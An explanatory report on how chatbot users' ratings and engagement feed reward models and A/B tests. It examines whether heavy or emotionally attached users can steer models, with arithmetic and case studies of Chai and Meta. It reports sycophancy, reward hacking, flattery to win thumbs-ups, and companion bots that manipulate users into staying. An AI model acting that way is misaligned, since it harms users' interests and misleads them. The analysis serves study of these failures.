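# Heavy and emotionally invested users in the feedback that trains chatbots

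## How user ratings reach a chatbot's training

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' feedback and train later versions partly on it. Users give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, pick the better of two answers, ask for another attempt, or come back the next day. Each person can give as much feedback as they like. If every rating counts equally, one person who rates a thousand answers could influence the next model as much as a thousand people who rate one answer each.

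A prolific rater's influence on training depends on how the company weights ratings. Suppose one user gives 1,000 ratings and 1,000 other users give one each. Under pooled weighting, every rating counts equally, so the prolific rater has half the influence. Under per-user weighting, every person counts equally however many ratings they give, so the same rater has about 0.1%, a difference of a factor of about 500. The choice matters mainly if prolific raters want different things from other users. The worry is that some do, and in particular that people who rely on a chatbot for company or emotional support may rate more than others and reward different answers.

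### From a click to a changed model

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict text, which the company then adjusts in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

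People cannot score every answer a chatbot generates during training, so companies train a second model to do it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such judgments to predict how a person would rate other answers, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A thumbs-up for a consoling answer about a divorce may therefore shift the reward model slightly and influence the answers other people get, including people who have never rated anything.

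*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the whole process, from user ratings to a trained model, in a working product. Users could mark a message with a "Love" reaction. The developers trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to receive one, then gave that prediction a moderate weight in training one candidate model and a heavier weight in training another. They randomly assigned users to the existing model or one of the candidates, with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavier one, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavier weight also produced reward hacking, in which a model learns habits that raise its score without improving its answers. The developers measured reactions per message, so the increases could have come from many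 people clicking a little more often or a few people clicking much more often.

Other methods adjust the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, build such pairs from ordinary conversation. When a user complains or asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer, y⁺, and the original becomes the rejected one, y⁻. A technique called direct preference optimization then raises the following quantity, averaged over the pairs from all users:

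log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model responds to each preference. The quantity grows as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because the average is taken over pairs, a user whose conversations yield a hundred pairs enters it a hundred times, unless the developer draws the pairs so that each user counts once. Jin and colleagues also give the model a summary of each user's tastes, so it can learn that preferences differ between users.

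Much of the data for post-training comes from paid annotators rather than users. The company picks their prompts, writes the criteria and sets the number of judgments each annotator makes, so one annotator's share grows only if the company assigns more work. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes a typical process, in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and human reviewers evaluate them. Users choose their own subjects, rate when an answer pleases or annoys them, and can give as many or as few ratings as they like. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people and analyzed ChatGPT's interface, and concluded that its buttons encourage simple, frequent, individual feedback and discourage discussion among users.

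The two sources can end up in the same reward model, sometimes with good results. Cooper and Zafiroglu write that OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with additional comparison data to train reward models for GPT-4, which invented facts less often than its predecessor. Few people would want to exclude feedback from a heavy contributor who flags hundreds of factual errors.

### A/B tests and implicit signals

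Thumbs, stars and choices between two answers are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behavior that the company interprets as approval or disapproval, such as replying, regenerating an answer, staying in a long conversation or returning the next day. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat-1M, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were renewed attempts in which the user refined the request or criticized the answer, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of what users wrote. A developer who learns from follow-up messages will therefore get most of its feedback from people who keep talking, and most of that feedback will be corrections.

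User feedback can also influence a chatbot without entering its training. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The company learns which finished version the testers preferred and may then release it to everyone. Favorable test results contributed to the release of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

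These tests also overrepresent frequent visitors. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 daily visitors and about 50 of the others, so daily visitors make up half of the users but about two-thirds of the sample. Under fairly general conditions, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. Giving each participant equal weight would not fix this on its own, because too few of the participants could still be occasional visitors. If the company counts messages or ratings instead, daily visitors may have even more influence on the results.

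OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but acknowledges that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites New York Times reporting that return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. A daily return rate limits how much one person can add, because someone who sends 300 messages in a day counts the same as someone who sends one. It still favors whatever brings people back, which could be a useful tool or a feeling of being understood.

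### Heavy users and attached users

A heavy user sends far more messages, or is active on far more days, than the typical user. Researchers use different cut-offs, so a figure for heavy users means little without its cut-off. An attached user is emotionally invested in a chatbot and treats it as a friend, a partner or a main source of support. The groups overlap, but a programmer may send hundreds of messages a day without feeling attached to the chatbot, and a widower who talks to it for only ten minutes each evening may dread losing it.

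In joint research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab reported that people with a stronger tendency toward attachment in relationships, and people who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects from using a chatbot. Separately, long daily use was associated with worse outcomes. Both findings are correlations, and neither measures how often users click a rating button.

Even if attached users are a small share of all users, there can be many of them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose that model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, and described a revolt by users who found the newer model cold. Not everyone in that 0.1% was necessarily attached, and nobody has published how much they rated. Under pooled weighting,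 the group's influence would depend on how often its members rated. If they rated as often as everyone else, they would supply 0.1% of the ratings. To supply 10%, they would have to rate about 111 times as often.

People disagree about how serious the problem is. Some think a few attached users can steer the model for everyone, because they give so much feedback and want something so particular. Others answer that heavy users know the product best, and that their ratings should count more because they use it more. Still others blame the reliance on momentary approval, whoever gives it, so they think counting users more equally would not fix the problem. Which view is right depends on how unevenly ratings fall across users, what attached users reward, how training uses a minority's ratings, and whether limiting each user's weight changes the result.

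### What companies disclose

The large developers disclose that feedback may enter training, and a rating often brings the surrounding conversation with it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs rating, even when the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a Claude user gives feedback, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train its models. The commercial version of that article makes the same exception for business customers, whose conversations Anthropic does not train on by default. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying explanations, a user who has switched off stored activity but submits feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats. People who have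 refused training on their chats can therefore still affect the next model through their conversations if they rate answers, but mostly cannot otherwise.

Disclosures about particular models are less detailed. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Anthropic gives the most specific account of feedback. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, names thumbs and feedback buttons as a source of conversations for training and lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning. Among its later models, Claude Haiku 5.5 was trained partly on user data from feedback or bug reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have been, according to Anthropic (2026).

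OpenAI writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but it does not mention ratings. Google lists chats with Gemini and human-preference data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), without explaining whether the preferences came from users, paid raters or both. Meta answers yes to the question about user interactions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), and describes the services involved in a single line about Facebook and Instagram.

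The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades these documents for transparency. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro earn a C+, and those for Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark earn a C. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group also objects to phrases such as "may use" because they don't show whether a company took the step.

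Better wording would still not show how much influence heavy users have. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which contains the form companies fill in, requires little more on user data than a yes-or-no answer and a general description of the services involved. A company could complete the form fully without disclosing how many ratings each user gave, whether it capped them, or how much weight the ratings had relative to paid annotators' judgments. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback after the withdrawn GPT-4o update, but it did not explain the change.

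Privacy protections may make it harder even for the companies to count how many ratings each user gives. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using it and does not combine the feedback with that person's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If a training team cannot tell that a thousand ratings came from one person, it cannot give them the weight of one person. Either company could count a user's ratings before cutting the link, or replace the user's ID with a random code, but neither describes doing so in the notices that explain these practices.

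## The view that a few attached users can steer the model

No company has published how many ratings each of its users gives, so the case for worrying about attached users starts with arithmetic.

### How 2% of users could supply 45% of the ratings

Three numbers determine how much feedback a group supplies: its share of users (n), the messages each member sends (m), and the ratings each member gives per message (r). To get the group's share of all feedback, multiply the three and divide by the total for all groups:

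share of group g = n_g m_g r_g / Σ_h n_h m_h r_h

The sum covers every group h, including g. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, two moderate differences can combine into a very large one.

In an invented example, attached users are 2% of all users. Each sends 20 times as many messages as a typical other user and is twice as likely to rate any given message, so each gives 40 times as many ratings. If there are 100 users and the other 98 give one rating each, the two attached users give 80 of the 178 ratings, or about 45%.

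Now suppose users compare two replies to someone who has just said goodnight. One wishes the person a good night, and the other is clingy and pleads with them to stay. Attached users favor the clingy reply in 90% of their ratings, and everyone else favors it in 40%. Under pooled weighting, the clingy reply gets 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 40%, or about 62%. Under per-user weighting, it gets 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 40%, or 41%. The same ratings therefore favor the clingy reply under pooled weighting and the other reply under per-user weighting.

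The result is sensitive to the numbers. For the clingy reply to win with these preferences, attached users must supply more than 20% of the ratings, so each must give at least 12 times as many ratings as another user. If they send 20 times as many messages but rate half as often per message, perhaps because they are absorbed in the conversation, their share drops to 17% and the clingy reply narrowly loses. Rating habits therefore matter as much as message counts, but outsiders know much less about rating habits.

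Training can also turn a modest lead in the ratings into a reply the model gives almost every time. The usual kind of reward model, a Bradley-Terry model, scores replies so that the gap between two scores equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of ratings that favor the first reply. In the example, the clingy reply scores 0.51 higher than the other reply under pooled weighting and 0.36 lower under per-user weighting. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the starting model. If training fully optimizes this objective, it multiplies the odds of the clingy reply by exp(gap / β). With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the trained model gives the clingy reply more than 99% of the time under pooled weighting and less than 3% under per-user weighting.

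Real training stops short of that ideal, and companies mix user feedback with other reward signals. If the rest of the reward came from paid annotators whose preferences matched the per-user average, user feedback would need about 42% of the total weight before the clingy reply earned the higher reward. A company that gives thumbs ratings a small weight is at less risk from this particular mechanism, even if a few people give most of them.

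### Volume and preference have to move together

The example has two groups, but the same reasoning works for any number of users with any mix of habits. Let user i give v_i ratings, of which a fraction p_i favor the clingy reply, and let there be N users. The two ways of counting are:

per-user average = (1/N) Σ p_i = p̄

pooled average = Σ v_i p_i / Σ v_i

Divide the top and bottom of the pooled average by N. The bottom becomes v̄, the mean number of ratings per user, and the top becomes the mean of v_i p_i. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so the top equals Cov(v, p) + v̄ p̄. Dividing by v̄ and subtracting p̄ gives:

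pooled average − per-user average = Cov(v, p) / v̄

In the invented example, the covariance is 0.382 and the mean volume is 1.78. Dividing the covariance by the mean volume gives 0.215, the gap between 41% and 62%.

Uneven use alone therefore doesn't shift the result. If prolific raters had the same tastes as everyone else on average, the covariance would be zero, even if a small group supplied nearly all the ratings. The covariance could also be negative if, for example, the heaviest users were mostly programmers who find clinginess annoying. Pooled weighting would then make the model less clingy than the average user wants.

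The link between use and taste need not be strong, however. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the gap can also be written as:

gap = correlation × (standard deviation of v / v̄) × standard deviation of p

The middle factor measures how much the number of ratings varies from person to person. It has no fixed upper limit and is about 3 in the example. If it stayed at 3, the correlation between volume and preference were only 0.1, and the standard deviation of preferences were 0.3, pooled weighting would still shift the result by nine percentage points, enough to reverse a close contest but not a lopsided one.

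People who never rate anything complicate the comparison, because the company doesn't see their preferences and in practice can only average over the people who rate. If attached users are more likely to rate at all, they will remain overrepresented even with a cap on each user's ratings. Averaging also relies on the assumption that the model behaves the same way toward everyone, but *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated training in which some users were especially vulnerable to manipulation.

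At least one large assistant's developers have treated the link between volume and response as a practical problem. When someone opens Xiaobu, the phone maker OPPO's assistant, it suggests several things to ask. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, trained the model behind these suggestions on users' clicks. They write that very active users supply a disproportionate share of the data, and they weight each group of users by the following formula, in which σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

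w = σ(average click rate − the group's click rate) + 0.5

Click rates are in percentage points. A group that clicks at the average rate gets a weight of 1, and a group one point above the average gets about 0.77. The formula reduces the influence of active users only if they click at a higher rate than others, so the design depends on volume and approval rising together. The correction is also too small to cancel a fortyfold difference in volume, because the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and Shi and colleagues soften it further by combining it with a second weight. Clicking on a suggested question is also very different from loving a chatbot. Xiaobu is evidence that heavy users' feedback can differ from other people's in a product with over 150 million monthly users, but it doesn't show what attached users want.

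### Chai's training data

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its developers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), gave an unusually detailed account of learning from users' behavior. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They used user feedback to train a much smaller reward model, but not the chatbot itself. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

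The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. Every reply produced its own row, so a conversation with 500 replies appeared 100 times as often as one with five. This is a plain case of pooled weighting by chatbot reply.

Irvine and colleagues labeled replies using three kinds of user behavior. First, they counted a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of messages, often one or two. Second, they counted a reply as good unless the user asked for another version. Third, they used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they did little to separate good replies from excellent ones.

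Reward models that predicted whether the user would continue lengthened conversations most. With 12 million rows of training data, one raised the mean conversation length by 51% over the same chatbot without a reward model. One that predicted retries raised it by 21%. Each tenfold increase in rows added about 11 percentage points, and the largest gain in any test was about 70%. Reward models trained on star ratings added less than 10%.

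A separate test followed new users for 30 days and measured retention, the fraction who used the app on a given day after their first conversation. The figures are changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
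| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures support part of the worry. The people in this test were new, so the reward model had learned from other users' feedback, and its choices still changed how many of the new users came back. But retention counts each person once, so a few enthusiasts having very long conversations could not have produced a 30% gain. Irvine and colleagues also did not train a version in which every user counted equally, which would have shown whether heavy users' data made a difference. The table also shows that the label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least.

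People who have long conversations supply more rows of training data, and the continuation labels automatically give those rows a higher rate of approval. Suppose a reply counts as engaging only if at least two more user messages follow it. The last two replies in every conversation then count as failures and all the earlier ones as successes. A conversation with five replies contributes three successes in five rows, or 60%, while one with 250 replies contributes 248 in 250, or 99%. Some of this effect cancels out when the reward model chooses between candidate replies to the same message, because all the candidates share the same conversation. What the model has learned about the replies themselves does not cancel out, and many of its examples of success came from long conversations.

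### How long the longest conversations were

Irvine and colleagues also published the lengths of the 531,044 conversations on Chai on October 25, 2022, leaving out those in which the user never replied. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, 1.2% lasted more than 500, and 0.1% lasted more than 5,000.

By these figures, the longest 1.2% of conversations held at least twice as many messages as the shortest half. In every 1,000 conversations, the shortest 500 have at most ten messages each, or 5,000 in total. The longest 12 include one with more than 5,000 messages and 11 with more than 500 each, or more than 10,500 in total. The true ratio was probably higher, because this calculation uses the minimum possible length for each long conversation and the maximum for each short one.

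Long conversations are rare but account for a great deal of the text. Their lengths roughly follow a power law with a slope of −1.8, so conversations of a given length are about 63 times as common as those ten times as long. But the longer conversations have ten times as many messages each, and there are ten times as many possible lengths between 500 and 5,000 messages as between 50 and 500. At that slope, the longer range holds about 1.6 times as many messages as the shorter one. Chai's percentages for the longest conversations imply a slightly steeper slope, at which the two ranges would hold similar amounts.

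Conversation lengths are so uneven that the average never stabilizes, because a few enormous conversations can shift it. Irvine and colleagues therefore redefined their measure of conversation length to cover only conversations of up to 100 messages, so the reported gains come from conversations of fairly ordinary size. The researchers describe no such limit on the training rows, so a conversation too long to count in the results could still have supplied hundreds of examples to the reward model.

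Uneven conversation lengths do not necessarily mean that users contributed unequally, though. Suppose every user had one conversation of 500 messages with a favorite character and 40 conversations of ten messages with others. Conversation lengths would be extremely uneven, but every user would supply the same number of rows. Alternatively, the same few people may have had most of the long conversations, which would make the inequality between users even greater than the inequality between conversations. Payment probably affected who had long conversations, because people without a subscription could send at most 70 messages a day and would have needed more than a week to reach 500. Users were also not asked how they felt about their chatbots, and some of the longest conversations may have been love affairs while others may have been long fantasy adventures.

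### What Chai has published since

Chai Research, the company behind the app, gives daily totals in an undated blog post about the same work. The app served more than 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them (14 million), edited 3% (2.1 million) and gave star ratings to 1% (700,000). Conversations ended after about 6 million replies. The three implicit signals (retries, edits and ended conversations) together outnumbered the star ratings by more than 30 to 1.

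A group's share of the feedback depends on how many messages it sends and how often those messages produce labels. A heavy user who never clicks a rating has no influence on feedback from explicit ratings. With implicit signals, every reply gets a label because the user either continues or stops. The number of labels per message is about the same for everyone, so a group's share of the feedback roughly matches its share of the messages. The company built a dataset of 170 million rows by sampling across dates and versions of the model, and it mentions no balancing by user.

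Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used the same 2023 reward model. Three chatbots took turns at random within a conversation, and the reward model chose among each one's candidate replies. The blend beat a much larger OpenAI model on retention and on average time per user in the app. Average time, like a count of rows, gives the most weight to the people who chat longest.

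Chai still tunes its models on user feedback, now at a far larger scale. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback among its current techniques, but the newest paper listed dates from January 2024. According to Chai Research's *AI Post Training*, the company has increased the computing power for its reinforcement learning tenfold and now builds on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company describes its models as optimized for user retention. It has not published a breakdown of feedback by user for either the old system or the new one.

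### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has described a more recent system of the same kind, in which users create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of the underlying model. Like Chai, they trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, in this case within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They also tried using love reactions, thumbs-down and written comments.

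They decided that these predictions were unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model could raise its score by being flattering. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied greatly by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions from the activity, without judging the quality of the reply. The steering argument depends on feedback differing between kinds of use, and this difference was measured here. However, the measurement does not show which kind of use drew more approval per user, or that people who enjoy romantic role-play are attached to the chatbot.

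Another of their findings adds a factor to the share formula, which is how likely the developer is to select a group's messages for training. Developers often look for difficult prompts by picking those where the model's replies get the lowest average scores. At Meta, long conversations got systematically lower scores regardless of difficulty, so this method unintentionally overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. The team switched to picking prompts where the scores of different replies varied most.

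Meta's design also limits how far any group of users could steer the model through their reactions. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal, and Meta used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as additional scores for choosing training examples. Enthusiastic users could still influence the model indirectly, because many of the prompts came from real conversations. Meta capped each character's share of the selected conversations at 3% to keep popular characters from dominating. Nie and colleagues list no limit on individual users, so someone who talked at length with 30 different characters could contribute far more than someone who tried one.

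Heavy users could also affect which version Meta released. The company judged new versions in week-long A/B tests using two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active, so nobody can add more than a full week. Depth is the total amount of engagement per active user, which has no such cap, so one person can add a great deal to it. Counting active days still leaves some distortion, but it can be small. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* simulated a two-week test in which a new feature had more effect on frequent users, and the standard estimate was about 7% too high. Meta's eleventh version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, which would fit either a minority of users talking much more or most users talking somewhat more on the days they were already active.

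## The view that heavy users' ratings deserve their weight

Pooled weighting gives more influence to people who rate more, and there are three reasons to think they should have it. Heavy users have seen more of a chatbot's mistakes than anyone else. Some of them also have more to lose when it changes. Adults who enjoy a chatbot's company can reasonably object if someone else decides that their preferences don't count. A person could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

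### What heavy users know

Practice seems to improve people's judgment of AI writing, at least in some settings. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. The four who never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often used language models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same set and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Across the whole study, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

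The sample of five people is very small, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done well. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found no significant link between how often people used language models and how well they recognized AI text. The skill may come from editing AI prose rather than from using chatbots a lot.

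Experienced users also seem to get more out of a chatbot. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about 4 points more likely after adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have quit before six months. The comparison is also based on time since sign-up, not on how heavily people used Claude.

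Even accurate user feedback would add little if a language model could find the same faults without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether models can. They had a model plant four kinds of error in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model and a small one then tried to improve each answer, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

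| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger model compared the two revisions and could choose either one or call a tie. For the real conversations, it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time when the large model had written the revisions, and 54% when the small one had. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that users supply information the models lack, and that automated judges hide its value by rewarding changes of style.

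The planted errors are the stronger evidence because the complaints about them were correct by design. In the real conversations, a revision counted as a fix if it addressed the user's complaint, even if the user was wrong. Revisions written with the complaint in view therefore had an advantage. The automated verdicts on those fixes also agreed only weakly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

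The complaints were also written in words, which carry more information than a click. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, the gain on planted errors fell from 9 points to about 3 for the large model and from 32 to about 10 for the small one.

The study did not train a model on the feedback, and earlier attempts at this had mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on answers rewritten to address complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. They also found that praise tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic, often because the chatbot had agreed to something inappropriate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disappointing results to automated judges, but that would not explain why users praised the chatbot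 for agreeing to inappropriate requests.

Jin and colleagues got better results from the method described earlier, in which a model rewrites its answers after users complain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had another model play the role of each user and compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 54.9% after, when it also had a summary of the user's tastes. A version trained on rewrites made without the complaints won 47.3%, so the complaints accounted for roughly a third of the gain. Ten human judges preferred the trained model to the starting one 73% of the time.

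The same experiment gives less support to weighting users by how much they contribute. With the same amount of data, training on 1,268 users who each contributed a little worked better than training on ten who contributed a lot. Jin and colleagues also dropped everyone with more than 100 conversations, because many of those accounts sent instructions written by programs. Without a filter for the quality of the rewrites, the gain was only about 2.5 points.

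### How much extra weight knowledge could justify

A developer who wants to estimate what the average user prefers learns something from each additional rating, but less and less from the same person. Suppose preferences vary between users with variance τ², and one user's ratings vary around that user's own preference with variance s². If user i gives n_i ratings, the most precise estimate weights that user in proportion to:

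1 / (τ² + s² / n_i)

If all users have the same underlying preferences and their ratings differ only by chance, τ² is zero and each user's weight is proportional to n_i, as in pooled weighting. If their preferences differ, a user's weight levels off as n_i grows, because additional ratings from one person give information only about that person's taste.

In a close contest where preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3, τ² is 0.09 and s² is 0.16. Someone who gives 1,000 ratings should then have about 2.8 times the weight of someone who gives one, rather than the 1,000 times that pooled weighting would give them. The formula also assumes that prolific raters have typical tastes. If they don't, even 2.8 times the weight brings back some of the bias.

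The argument that heavy users' knowledge justifies the weight of their ratings is strongest for questions with a right answer. Users broadly agree that code should run, but they differ on how affectionate a goodnight message should be.

Skill at work tasks also doesn't make someone a good judge of emotional replies. Personal conversations made up 38% of the total for the experienced Claude users, who had signed up a year earlier, and 44% for the newest users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise and complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it vegan. Their filter kept only 48% of the real complaints as relevant to other people. They suggest that the rest may be useful for personalization but should not shape a model for everyone. The best evidence for heavy users' knowledge therefore excludes most of the feedback from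 attached users that worries people.

Companion users have expertise of their own. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community, describes members who write detailed instructions to preserve a companion's voice and who correct it constantly. One advised: "When it drifts, say so. When it lands, affirm it." Someone who does this every day can probably tell sooner than a paid annotator that an update has made the chatbot colder. They may be less able to tell how the relationship affects the rest of their life. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one woman said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. If she had given one of the companion's replies a thumbs-up, the developer would have learned only that she liked it.

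### Whether a larger stake earns a larger say

A change to a chatbot that only inconveniences some people can leave others grieving. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports on research in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, dozens of its users contacted the researcher Banks, who told Scientific American of "the expression of deep grief." A petition titled *Allow adults to be vulnerable* describes ChatGPT as a daily refuge for adults who have nobody else to confide in.

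If people should have influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, these users have a claim to more than an equal share. For example, 100 users might be choosing between a warm chatbot and a cooler one. The cooler one would raise the well-being of 98 of them by one unit each, but losing the warm one would lower the well-being of the other two by 100 units each. With one vote per person, the cooler chatbot would win 98 to 2 and leave the group 102 units worse off, whereas weighting votes by stake would keep the warm one.

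Defenders of equal votes can answer that nobody can measure those units, and that anyone who wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate. Equal votes also treat people as equals, whatever they care about. Democracies usually protect minorities with a lot at stake by giving them rights rather than extra votes. A company could do something similar by announcing changes in advance or keeping an old model available. The petition *We Deserve Connection* asks for notice before major changes and a separate companion model that verified adults can choose. Neither would require giving its signers' ratings more weight in training.

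Pooled weighting would not put the stake principle into practice anyway, because it weights people by how active they are. A parent who asks one question about a custody hearing may have more at stake than someone who spends all weekend on a fantasy adventure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 404 regular companion users in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Pooled weighting also gives no weight to people who have a stake in a chatbot's behavior but don't rate it, such as the woman's boyfriend.

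A chatbot can also cause heavy use. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion chatbots that claimed to need them and pressed them to keep talking. One woman's chatbot constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it. A system that treats continued conversation as approval would count each reassuring message in the chatbot's favor. A developer who gave her more influence because she sent so many messages would be rewarding the pressure that led her to send them.

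Dependence may likewise lead people to send more messages without benefiting more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some studies link heavy companion use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 users of the companion app Replika, in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. These are correlations, and lonely people may seek out companion chatbots. But they make it hard to treat heavy use or a high opinion of the chatbot as a measure of how much it helps.

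Companion users' own accounts are more favorable. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 25.4% reported a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency. The posts came from a community that exists to support relationships with AI companions, so people who had left unhappy would rarely appear.

A chatbot can greatly help or harm someone who depends on it, which is a reason for the company to give that person's interests more weight. That reason justifies giving their clicks more weight only if the clicks are a good guide to those interests, and clicks may be a poor guide when someone is dependent.

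### Preferences and diagnoses

Many companion users object less to losing influence than to the reason people give for it. The petition *We Deserve Connection* states the objection mildly: "Safety is important — but so is autonomy." Another petition, *Destigmatize “AI Psychosis” Narrative & Delegitimize Its Moral Panic*, accuses OpenAI of "pathologizing our grief" and of restricting users to protect itself. Lai (2026), who analyzed 1,482 social media posts, identified the loss of choice as a key catalyst of the wider protests over GPT-4o.

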